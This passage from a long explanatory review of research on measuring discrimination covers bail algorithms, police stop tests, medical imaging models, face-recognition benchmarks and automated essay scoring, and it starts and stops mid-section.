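| Would not commit misconduct | 65.4 | 56.4 |
| Of these, released | 56.3 (86%) | 46.4 (82%) |
| Would commit misconduct | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Of these, released | 20.4 (59%) | 23.1 (53%) |

Black defendants have lower release rates in both situations. The average of the two gaps, weighted by how common each situation is, accounts for a little under 5 percentage points of the total 7.2-point gap. The full analysis, which also adjusts for differences between courts and shifts, attributes 4.2 points of a 6.8-point gap, or 62 percent, to discrimination. Two other ways of extending the trend gave 5.4 points, or 79 percent. By the lower estimate, 87 percent of judges discriminated against Black defendants, and closing the gap would have meant releasing about 2,609 more Black defendants a year.

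The result doesn't depend much on the exact trend. For discrimination to be zero, the misconduct rate among Black defendants would have to be 51.6 percent. That is 17 percentage points above the estimate for white defendants, a gap nearly twice as large as the one the economists found. Limits calculated without a trend, from judges who release about 90 percent of defendants, put discrimination between 4 and 7 percentage points.

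The study also shows why the usual adjustments for criminal record and current charge can mislead. They reduced the estimate from 4.2 points to 3.5. If judges put too much weight on a long record, and Black defendants have longer records than white defendants who are equally likely to commit misconduct, then adjusting for the record hides part of the disparity.

Arnold and colleagues count as discrimination both prejudice and statistical discrimination, in which a judge acts on accurate beliefs about risk that differ by race. Their measure is a version of equal error rates, a standard that even a calibrated score will generally fail when base rates differ. Someone who thinks fairness requires only accurate predictions and one threshold for everybody would therefore not accept the 62 percent as a measure of unfairness. The economists defend their measure by citing the legal doctrine of disparate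 impact, under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever anyone intended. In a further analysis that modelled how judges decide, they found evidence of both statistical discrimination and racial bias. The outcome tests that researchers use on police searches would detect only the racial bias.

Misconduct also includes new arrests, which depend on the police. If police are quicker to rearrest Black defendants, the study overestimates their risk and underestimates discrimination. The economists found a similar result when they counted only missed court dates, which is reassuring.

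### The same test for algorithms

In a companion paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), the three economists applied the test to an algorithm like the one in the 2018 study. They trained it on released defendants without data on race, ethnicity or sex, and set the threshold so that it would recommend releasing 73 percent of defendants, the same share the judges released. Its recommended release rate was 7.9 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, nearly twice the judges' gap. A simpler score, modelled on the Public Safety Assessment, had a gap of 6.7 points.

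Most of the algorithm's racial gap comes from defendants who would commit misconduct. The study's estimates imply that the algorithm would release 65 percent of such white defendants and 49 percent of such Black defendants. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the gap was clearly different from zero only when the algorithm released relatively few people. So at the usual release rate, the unfairness is mainly leniency toward white defendants who would commit misconduct, and much less the jailing of Black defendants who would not. A policy that gives one group more undeserved chances is still hard to defend, though some readers will find it less troubling than jailing people who would not commit misconduct.

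This result is probably compatible with the 2018 finding that an algorithm could reduce racial disparities, though the two seem to conflict. The earlier study described what a court could achieve with good predictions, while Arnold and colleagues measured what happens if the court applies one threshold and does nothing else about race. The gap also shrinks as the algorithm releases more people, so a court that used better predictions to jail fewer people would have a smaller gap.

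Selective labels had little effect on the gap in New York. Measuring it only among released defendants, whose outcomes are known, would have given a figure 1.2 points lower. An auditor without randomly assigned cases would have reached roughly the right answer there, but might not elsewhere.

### Building a score from incomplete records

*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) goes from measuring the problem to correcting it. It deals with scores that add up weighted inputs, as most court tools do. For such a score, the gap between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct is:

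gap = Σ (difference in the input × weight of the input)

The sum covers all the inputs, and each difference is between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Suppose these Black defendants have 0.5 more past convictions on average than the white defendants, perhaps because of heavier policing, and each conviction adds 4 points to the score. Convictions then contribute 2 points to the gap.

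The remedy is to subtract the difference before building the score. In the example, the developer would take 0.5 off every Black defendant's count of convictions, make a similar adjustment to every other input, and then fit the model to the adjusted data. Because some defendants' outcomes are unknown, the economists again used the variation between judges to estimate the averages and correlations they needed.

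A conventional score rated Black defendants 2.5 percentage points (8 percent) riskier than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The new score eliminated this gap and reduced the average squared error of the predictions by 12.1 percent. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch" and credit the gain in accuracy to the correction for missing outcomes, so the result doesn't show that removing a racial gap generally makes a score more accurate.

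It isn't clear that an American court could legally use a score adjusted for race. A conventional score may violate the rules on disparate impact, but the adjusted one might count as disparate treatment, because two people with identical records would get different scores if one were Black and the other white. It would still fail some other definitions of fairness.

### When judges overrule the algorithm

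The simulated gains assume that judges follow the algorithm's recommendations, but in practice they often don't. In the first randomised field trial of a bail score, judges followed its recommendations about 70 percent of the time. Whether their departures are a problem depends on whether they have relevant information that the algorithm lacks.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether judges improve on an algorithm's recommendations by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge overrules the algorithm only because she is more lenient, she will release more people, but the misconduct rate among those she releases should match the algorithm's rate if it released the same number. A lower rate means she is better than the algorithm at choosing whom to release, and a higher rate means her overrides lead to worse choices.

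Some judges beat the algorithm. To find out why, the researchers searched the case reports for details the algorithm didn't use, including homelessness, out-of-state addresses, aggravating circumstances and the pretrial officer's recommendation. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct.

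The extra details also helped a model predict the decisions of the better judges, but not those of the worse ones. This suggests that good overrides come from using relevant information consistently, and that a court might get some of the benefit by adding that information to the tool. The study covered only 62 judges, so these patterns are tentative.

### Where the method can be used

New York is unusually well suited to this research. It has hundreds of judges, a rota that mixes their cases, and a narrow legal test for bail. Several of its judges release a high share of defendants, though none releases nearly everyone. Most of the evidence also comes from New York. The 2018 study and Rambachan's used the same data, and Arnold and colleagues studied the same city's courts, so these results don't independently confirm one another.

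Arnold and colleagues suggest that the method could also work for medical diagnoses, loans and foster care placements. Some hospitals assign emergency patients to whichever doctor is free, which is fairly close to assigning court cases by rota. The method is harder to use in schools. If one principal decides every suspension at a school, there is no second principal with similar students to compare. Parents and students also often choose their schools and courses, so the students in different schools or courses may not be similar.

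## Using models to find inequities in institutions

The New York bail studies used an algorithm's predictions to look for mistakes and discrimination by judges. Researchers have examined doctors, police officers and schools in a similar way, with models that measure how an institution treats people but don't make decisions about them. A related question is whether the algorithms that institutions already use make discrimination easier to prove.

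### Questioning an algorithm instead of a person

Someone who sues over discrimination often has to show why an institution decided as it did, but officials may lie about their reasons or not know them. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that an algorithm should be easier to examine. An investigator can check what data its designers used and what outcome they chose to predict. The investigator can also change one fact about an applicant and see whether the score changes, which nobody can do with a loan officer's decision.

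"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" argues that investigators can look for discrimination without understanding an algorithm's formula. The paper separates the program that scores applicants, which may be impossible to follow, from the program that builds it out of past data. The designers' instructions to the second program are specific enough for a court to examine. If a company's algorithm selects fewer women than men, an investigator can check whether the gap comes from the outcome the designers chose to predict, the inputs or the use of sex itself. If none of these explains it, the cause may lie outside the company, for example in unequal schooling.

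Using models to find inequities depends on access to their training data and records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require designers to store both, and they warn that discrimination could become harder to detect without such safeguards. Current practice often falls far short of these safeguards, as outsiders found when they audited COMPAS and PredPol.

Testing an algorithm by changing one fact about an applicant also has limits. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, point out that most scoring tools have no data on race. An audit of such a tool for a direct effect of race will correctly find none, even if the tool disadvantages one group for no good reason. The algorithm is also rarely the whole decision, and Fu and colleagues criticize research on bias for often studying algorithms apart from the people who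 use them. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that human overrides bring back the ambiguity of human decisions, although good records would show when the overrides happened.

### Knee pain that radiologists couldn't explain

Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Something outside the knee, such as stress, might be making their pain worse. Or the standard way of grading X-rays might miss damage that Black patients have, in which case some of them may be missing out on surgery.

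*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes Pierson and colleagues' study of this question as a new kind of project, because they developed an algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity. They used X-rays of 4,172 Americans who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Radiologists had already graded the knees on a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations.

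The researchers trained a neural network, a model that learns patterns from images, on 2,877 of the patients, mainly to predict the pain each patient reported. A model trained only to copy the radiologists' grades would also have missed what the radiologists missed. They then used the other 1,295 patients to measure how much of the racial gap in pain remained among knees with the same grade, and how much remained among knees with the same model score.

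| Comparison | Gap in pain between Black and other patients (100-point scale) | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 | |
| Same radiologist's grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Same model score | 6.1 | 43% |

So a good part of the pain that had seemed unrelated to the state of the knee appears to be visible on an X-ray. More than half of the gap is still unexplained, and the model predicts any one person's pain poorly, accounting for 16 percent of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10 percent for the standard grade. The researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee the model was using.

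The researchers also estimated that if doctors used the model's score to decide who might qualify for knee replacement, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would double, from 11 to 22 percent. This estimate is speculative because the study didn't observe how doctors choose patients for surgery or whether the additional patients would benefit.

### What else the knee model may have learned

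Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed that a model of this kind can easily mislead. According to Dartmouth Health, they used the same collection of X-rays to build models that could "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. A knee doesn't contain that information, so the models must have used some other pattern in the images. In related work, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes varied a lot between the clinical centers that took the X-rays, so a model could make good predictions by recognizing the center.

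A more serious possibility is that the pain model relied on race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* explains that neural networks can identify a patient's race from chest X-rays and other scans. If the pain model did this and gave Black patients worse scores only because Black patients in the training data reported more pain, adjusting for its score would shrink the racial gap in pain. A modeling error would then look like evidence that radiologists had overlooked an injury.

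Pierson's team found that their model predicted pain better than the standard grade did among Black patients and among other patients separately, so it wasn't only recognizing race. They also trained the model on data from four of the five clinical centers and tested it on the fifth. On average, it still explained 31 percent of the racial gap in pain, against 7 percent for the standard grade, so the result is unlikely to depend mainly on recognizing the center.

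In what may be their most informative experiment, the researchers trained a version of the model on no Black patients, so it couldn't have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still explained about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did. Versions trained on equally large but diverse groups explained 4.9 times as much as the standard grade. The researchers credit the difference to the diversity of the data, but another possible reason is that the version trained without Black patients couldn't use race as a shortcut for predicting pain. The X-rays probably do show something that the standard grade misses, but it may explain less than 43 percent of the gap.

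### Words in patients' notes

In *Negative Patient Descriptors*, Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022) used machine learning to find words such as "noncompliant" and "agitated" in 40,113 doctors' notes from a Chicago medical center. The odds that a patient's notes contained at least one negative description were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, after adjusting for health and social background.

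The model's output doesn't show whether a description was accurate. Some patients may have refused treatment, and a doctor may have called others noncompliant when they couldn't afford their medicine. Either way, the wording could affect later care, because the next doctor will probably read it.

### Why the outcome test can fail

Police records usually show whether a search of a driver found anything illegal. An outcome test compares the success rates of these searches across racial groups. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

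The test can go wrong when drivers carrying contraband are easier to spot in one group than in another. In an invented example, police stop 1,000 drivers from each of two groups, and 100 in each group are carrying contraband. Officers correctly judge each driver's chance of carrying it and search anyone whose chance is at least 10 percent.

| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers above the threshold | 400, each with a 20% chance | 100, each with a 60% chance |
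| Drivers below the threshold | 600, each with a 3.3% chance | 900, each with a 4.4% chance |
| Searches | 400 | 100 |
| Searches that find contraband | 80 (20%) | 60 (60%) |

The officers use the same rule for everyone, yet searches of Blues succeed three times as often, so the outcome test would wrongly suggest discrimination against Greens. The test compares average success rates, but discrimination depends on how much evidence officers require before they search someone. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. It can also hide real discrimination.

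### Estimating the officers' threshold

The threshold test is designed to estimate that minimum level of evidence directly. It assumes that officers judge each driver's chance of carrying contraband and search those above a threshold, which may differ by race and place. Researchers then fit a statistical model to many places at once, estimating the thresholds and the spread of risk within each group that best reproduce how often drivers are searched and how often those searches find contraband.

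*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) applied the threshold test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than white drivers. The ordinary outcome test had indicated discrimination against white drivers in Raleigh, but that result was probably wrong. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) applied an extended version of the method to other states and also found lower search thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers.

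The test's main weakness is that its result depends partly on the assumed model of officers' behavior. For example, if search policies vary within a police department, the test can indicate discrimination where none exists.

Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, propose a much simpler test, which reports discrimination only if police search a group more often and those searches succeed less often. It needs only these two rates for each group. If one group is generally riskier than the other and officers apply the same risk threshold to both, they will search the riskier group more often, and those searches will also succeed more often. A group that is searched more often but with less success must therefore face a lower threshold.

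In the proof, "generally riskier" means that the share of people at each level of risk who belong to one particular group steadily rises, or steadily falls, as risk increases. Gaebler and Goel found that this was approximately true in data on loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions. In simulations based on those data, their test was nearly always right when it indicated discrimination, while the ordinary outcome test often misidentified which group officials favored. The new test was frequently inconclusive when the groups' base rates were far apart.

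The new test would still fail in the Green and Blue example, because police search Greens more often and with less success. The condition doesn't hold there, because the share of Blues goes up and down as the risk rises. The drivers with a 3.3 or 20 percent chance are all Green, and those with a 4.4 or 60 percent chance are all Blue. A preprint, Gaebler and Goel (2024), includes a similar case from lending. A bank applies the same threshold to everybody, but it approves 38 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other, and the first group repays more often (67 percent against 62 percent). The new test would wrongly indicate that the bank discriminates.

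Gaebler and Goel applied their test to 2.8 million stops made by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on less evidence than Black people. The researchers consider that implausible because it conflicts with earlier research. Their argument is slightly circular, since some of that research used outcome tests.

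The test's key assumption couldn't be checked in the California data. Discrimination here means only that officers applied different thresholds to different groups, for whatever reason. The test doesn't measure how large that difference was, or any bias in whom police stopped in the first place.

### Comparing people with the same predicted risk

Detailed records allow a more direct comparison, but adjusting for everything in them can hide an inequity. Suppose officers frisk everyone whose movements they describe as furtive, even though such movements are unrelated to carrying a weapon. They describe 60 percent of Black pedestrians and 40 percent of white pedestrians this way. Comparing people with the same recorded movements would show no racial gap.

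Jung and colleagues measured racial disparities in police frisks by adjusting for a single number, the predicted chance that a person is carrying a weapon. They used records of 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York from 2008 to 2011, training a model on the first two years and comparing frisks in the last two. Officers frisked 57 percent of the Black pedestrians they stopped and 44 percent of the white ones, a gap of 13 percentage points. Adjusting for every recorded fact reduced the gap to between 3 and 4 points, but among people with the same predicted risk, it was about 15 points.

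The last figure is the largest because the white pedestrians were, on average, more likely to have a weapon. Few people of any race had one, and only 1.7 percent of frisks found a weapon. Officers frisked more than 40 percent of the people with the lowest predicted risk.

The predictions have a selective labels problem, because nobody knows whether the people whom officers didn't frisk were armed. Officers also saw things they didn't write down. To test how much this missing information might matter, the researchers removed 20 important facts from the records, including whether the person fitted a description, and predicted the risks again. The predictions changed by 0.7 percentage points on average. Errors of that size would still leave a gap of at least 7.5 points, so missing information is unlikely to explain the whole disparity.

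### Daylight and body cameras

Search records can't show whether police stop the right drivers, because there is no list of the people they could have stopped. Researchers can test for bias by comparing stops made at the same hour in daylight and after dark. At 7 p.m., for example, it is light in June and dark in December in much of the United States. The people driving at that hour are probably similar in both months, but officers can see a driver's race more easily in June. If Black drivers made up 30 percent of stops in daylight and 25 percent after dark, race probably influenced some of the daylight stops.

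Pierson and colleagues added this comparison to the national study of traffic stops before publishing it in 2020. Using nearly 100 million stops, they found that Black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark. The method can underestimate bias, since street lights reveal some drivers' race at night, and officers may guess it from the car or the neighborhood. Black drivers who expect unfair treatment may also drive more carefully in daylight. Seasonal changes in who is on the road could make the estimate of bias too high or too low.

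Body camera footage records what happens after police stop a driver. Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2017), in *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect*, studied transcripts of 981 traffic stops in Oakland. People who didn't know the driver's race rated 414 of the officers' remarks for respectfulness. The researchers trained a model on these ratings and used it to score all 36,738 remarks.

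Officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white drivers, and the gap remained after adjustment for the officer's race, the seriousness of the offense, the location and the result of the stop. The gap may partly reflect how the drivers spoke to the officers. Still, ordinary police records leave out how respectfully officers speak, and this comparison includes stops that ended without a search or an arrest.

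### Access to advanced math

There seems to be less evidence from schools. The clearest example is from Advanced Placement (AP) math, college-level courses taught in American high schools. In New York City, 24 percent of white students and 13 percent of Black students take at least one AP math course, according to NYU's *Black High School Students Less Likely to Enroll in AP Math Courses* (2024). Earlier studies disagreed about whether differences in preparation explain this gap, partly because they adjusted for different sets of grades and test scores.

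Souto-Maior and Shroff (2024), in *Differences in Academic Preparedness Do Not Fully Explain Black–White Enrollment Disparities*, used the same approach as Jung and colleagues. They predicted each student's chance of passing an AP math exam if the student took the course, then compared students at the same school who had the same predicted chance. Their data covered 42,469 students at 115 schools. Black students had about 30 percent lower odds of enrolling in the course than similarly prepared white students. For example, if 24 percent of the white students enrolled, about 18 percent of the similarly prepared Black students would.

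This suggests that better preparation in earlier grades wouldn't close the gap on its own. But the study can't separate the effect of a counselor's bad advice on enrollment from a student's own choice. Exam results exist only for students who took the exam, and the sample excluded anyone who had repeated or skipped a grade since seventh grade. If the model overestimated Black students' chances of passing, a fair placement process would appear to hold them back. Like Jung and colleagues, Souto-Maior and Shroff tested how much missing information could change their result.

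### When a finding led to a change

New York's police stops are the clearest case of statistics contributing to a legal remedy. In 2013 a federal court ruled in *Floyd v. City of New York* that the police had made the stops in a racially discriminatory way that violated the Constitution. The evidence included regressions much like the one that Jung and colleagues consider too lenient. Recorded stops had already begun to fall before the ruling, so the ruling doesn't explain the whole decline.

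California requires police to record data on every stop and trains officers on racial and cultural differences. The state's largest agencies made a million fewer stops in 2023 than in 2019, a drop of 26 percent, according to the Public Policy Institute of California's brief *Have Racial Disparities in Law Enforcement Stops Narrowed*. The institute lists the pandemic, the aftermath of George Floyd's murder, limits on stops for minor violations and a shortage of officers as possible causes. It describes its work as monitoring, not an evaluation of the law, so the drop isn't evidence that collecting the data changed how police behave.

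In *Expert Report of Matthew B Ross*, Ross (2024) wrote that many states had adopted his "Connecticut Model" for identifying and reducing racial disparities in traffic stops. Its adoption shows that officials found the method useful, but not that disparities fell.

In Oakland, researchers from the body-camera project used the footage to check whether training changed what officers said. Camp and colleagues reported in 2024 that after a course on respectful communication, officers were more likely to give drivers a reason for the stop, offer reassurance and express concern for their safety. The study compared stops before and after the training but had no comparison group of untrained officers, so other changes in the department could have contributed.

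## Laboratory tests with known answers: faces, medical images and student writing

In a benchmark test, researchers run a system on cases whose true answers they already know, then count its errors in each group. If they photographed the volunteers themselves, for example, they know which pictures show the same person. Researchers who study police frisks lack such complete answers because they never find out whether the people officers let go were carrying weapons.

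The drawback is that the result depends on the testers' choices. Changing the threshold or the mix of people can make a large gap between groups disappear. Face recognition is the clearest example.

### How a face search goes wrong

Software that unlocks a phone by face makes a one-to-one comparison between the face in front of it and one stored face. Police usually need a one-to-many search, which compares a photo of an unknown person with every photo in a database. The software gives each pair a similarity score and returns the photos that score above a threshold as candidates.

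The false positive rate here is how often a search for someone who isn't in the database still returns at least one candidate. The false negative rate is how often a search for someone who is in the database fails to return that person.

Every extra photo is another chance for a false match. If two different people match with probability m, and the database holds N photos, the false positive rate is:

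1 − (1 − m)^N

When the result is small, it is close to N × m. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from NIST, the US government's standards institute, gives a hypothetical example of a database with photos of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million, and it never matches a woman with a man. A thousand searches for women who aren't in the database would produce about 181 false positives, and a thousand searches for men who aren't in it would produce about 8, although women make up a fifth of the photos.

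A court could in principle set a separate threshold for each group, but this usually isn't possible in a face search, because the person in the photo hasn't been identified. NIST recommends choosing a threshold that keeps false positives acceptable for the group that has the most.

### What NIST finds across algorithms

NIST tests algorithms that developers submit. Its 2019 study used 18.27 million images and was the first to examine demographic differences in one-to-many search, according to NIST. For the current tests, it searches for 654,431 people in a database of about 350,000. It has no records of ethnicity, so it groups people by sex and by four regions of birth.

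The leading algorithms are very accurate, but most still make more errors for some groups than for others. These gaps are much larger for false positives than for false negatives. False positives are generally more common for women, for Asian and African faces, and for the very young and the old.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the algorithm. In one of NIST's examples, women born in East Asia had about 200 times the false positive rate of women born in Eastern Europe. In another, they never had more than three times the rate. Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database, which held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women. The gap per comparison is about 60-fold.

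Critics have objected that NIST's photos are too good to represent real use. NIST replies that false positive rates differ between groups even with good photos, and that nobody has fully worked out whether poor photos widen or narrow those gaps. Poor photos cause more false negatives, and underexposure of darker skin can make this worse for some groups.

### The British police database

UK police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software they were using dated from 2020, and its maker had updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

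The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested that software with photos of 401 volunteers, most from agencies for actors and extras. The laboratory added about 180,000 real custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold also returns candidates when the person isn't in the database, and all of those candidates are wrong.

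The next table converts the laboratory's false positive rates into the expected number of searches that return at least one false candidate. A single search can return several.

| Per 1,000 searches for people not in the database, number returning a false candidate | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 0 | 4 | 38 | 187 | 417 |
| All men | 0 | 1 | 15 | 73 | 232 |
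| Asian women | 0 | 0 | 30 | 209 | 480 |
| Asian men | 0 | 4 | 53 | 158 | 386 |
| Black women | 0 | 12 | 99 | 385 | 716 |
| Black men | 0 | 0 | 4 | 62 | 268 |
| White women | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 149 |
| White men | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 84 |

The strictest setting produces no false candidates for anyone, but it misses more people who are in the database.

| Per 1,000 searches for people in the database, number that miss them | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
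|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 71 | 24 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| All men | 92 | 27 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Asian women | 31 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Asian men | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Black women | 99 | 20 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Black men | 170 | 47 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| White women | 79 | 32 | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| White men | 95 | 30 | 12 | 7 | 2 |

The size of the disparity therefore depends on the threshold and on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. At 0.80, Black women have about 100 times as many false positives as white women. At 0.70, they have about five times as many, but the absolute gap is larger, at 567 searches per 1,000 compared with 98. The hundredfold figure is also uncertain because the rate for white women at 0.80 comes from roughly one search with a false positive, though there is no doubt that Black women have far more false positives than white women.

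"Black" as a single category would hide a lot. Black men have few false positives at 0.80 but the most misses at 0.90.

The real database is about 100 times larger than the test database and has a very different mix of people. In the arrest figures the laboratory cites, white men account for 69 percent of arrests among these six groups and Black women for 1 percent. If the custody photos have a similar mix, the real database has several hundred times as many white men as the test database, but only about six times as many Black women. Under NIST's formula, false candidates would be more common for everyone than in the test at any threshold, and the gap between these two groups would be smaller. Some algorithms don't follow the formula, so only a test on the full database could show whether this is true.

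### Who gets searched

A false match in this kind of search mainly puts the person in the database at risk, because they may become a suspect. False candidates usually belong to the same group as the person in the photo, so whose photos police submit affects who is falsely matched. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 percent of the top false candidates when the laboratory gave all six groups equal weight. When it weighted the searches to match arrests, their share fell to 9 percent, which is still about nine times their share of arrests. Asian men made up 27 percent of the false candidates but only 7 percent of arrests.

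Researchers running laboratory tests have to assume who will be searched. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), summarizing a Guardian report, gives real figures for a different system, in which officers photograph people with a phone. Ethnic minority people were 24 percent of those scanned in 2025, 11 percent of those arrested and about 7 percent of the local population. Because officers choose whom to scan, even an algorithm that made no mistakes would not remove that disparity.

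The laboratory tests also left out the people who check the results. The Home Office says a trained operator and an investigating officer must both review any match and look for other evidence. But police inspectors found in 2026 that some investigators didn't know they needed to, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

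### What changed after the test

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ministers in October, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained about getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56 to 14 percent.

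That drop is hard to interpret because, in the laboratory, even the strictest setting missed only 8 percent of the people who were in the database. Either most of the matches lost in real searches were false, or correct matches from CCTV and doorbell cameras score much lower than those from good photos. The first explanation would suggest that the higher threshold was an improvement, while the second would support the police complaint.

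The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the racial gaps are large.

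The public and the data protection regulator, the ICO, did not learn of this until late 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier.

The government has since bought a replacement from another supplier, Idemia, and planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and found that the software made no mistakes at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale. At a lower threshold of 2010, the false positive rate was 9.1 percent for Black women and 3.2 percent for white women, though the differences by ethnicity and sex weren't statistically significant.

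The perfect range exists because the lowest score for a true match (3981) was higher than the highest score for a false one (3051). Blurred photos could lower the scores of true matches, and a database of 19 million could raise the highest false score. If true and false scores overlap in real use, police will again have to choose between missing true matches and producing false candidates, and it is unclear how equal the errors would then be.

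### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Known answers are often less certain in medical imaging. Large collections of chest X-rays usually get their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports, so a model that repeats a radiologist's mistake can be marked correct.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*, trained models on several collections of labeled chest X-rays and counted how often the models classified a patient as healthy when the label listed a disease. The models missed disease more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people insured through Medicaid, the US program for people with low incomes. They missed it even more often in people who belonged to more than one of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

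The groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. A model produces that pattern if it gives one group lower scores overall and the hospital applies one threshold to everyone. The chest X-ray study *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics* confirmed that error rates differed between groups, but part of the gap disappeared when the groups were matched more closely on factors such as age and how common each disease was. Some of the gap had therefore come from the mix of patients in the test set.

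As with the knee X-rays, the models may be using race as a shortcut. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, measured how well such models can identify it. Given two X-rays, one from a patient of a particular race and one from a patient of another race, their models correctly picked the patient of that particular race 91 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the data. Predicting race from body mass index alone worked little better than guessing. The models could still infer race from images so degraded that a person could hardly recognize them as X-rays. These results don't prove that a diagnostic model uses race.

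Newer training methods haven't automatically solved the problem. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang and colleagues tested a model trained on X-rays paired with written reports, without separate disease labels. Overall, it was about as accurate as radiologists, but it missed disease more often than they did in marginalized groups, especially Black women. The model dated from 2022, so the result may not hold for the general-purpose models of 2026.

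A benchmark also can't measure what happens to the patient. A radiologist who looks at every image may catch what the model missed, or may trust the model and look less carefully.

### When the sensor is wrong

Pulse oximeters tend to read too high on darker skin, an error that enters the data before any model uses it. The device shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, which can distort the reading if the maker calibrates the device mainly on people with light skin.

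The small average difference that Martin and colleagues found in English patients can hide serious errors for individuals. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding and colleagues, 2020) examined pulse oximeter readings of 92 to 96 percent, a fairly reassuring range, from patients in a Michigan hospital. Blood samples showed dangerously low oxygen, below 88 percent, in 11.7 percent of those readings for Black patients and 3.6 percent for white patients.

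Earlier tests could easily have missed this. US guidance from 2013 asked makers to test a device on at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin or 15 percent of the group, whichever was larger. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration proposed testing on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones.

### Essay scores and human markers

An essay has no true score, so testers compare the software's scores with those given by human markers. A difference between them could be due to the software or the markers.

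*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) studied essays from two large tests, the TOEFL for learners of English and the GRE for applicants to graduate school. Human and machine scores were very similar for most groups, with some notable exceptions. Later work on the GRE found that the software gave higher scores than humans did to test takers from mainland China, and lower scores to African Americans. The testing company reduced the effect of these differences by using the software only to check a human's score. If the two scores differed widely, another human scored the essay.

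Language models can now score essays without training on marked examples. Johnson and Zhang (2024), in *Examining the responsible use of zero-shot AI approaches to scoring essays*, gave more than 13,000 essays by American students to OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a six-point scale, it scored them about 0.9 points lower than human markers on average, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students. A school could correct the average difference by adding 0.9 points to every score. The remaining 0.2-point gap for Asian American students is harder to explain, because they also had the highest human scores. A model that avoids giving top marks would lower their scores the most, whether or not it picked up anything about their background.

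### Detectors of AI-written text

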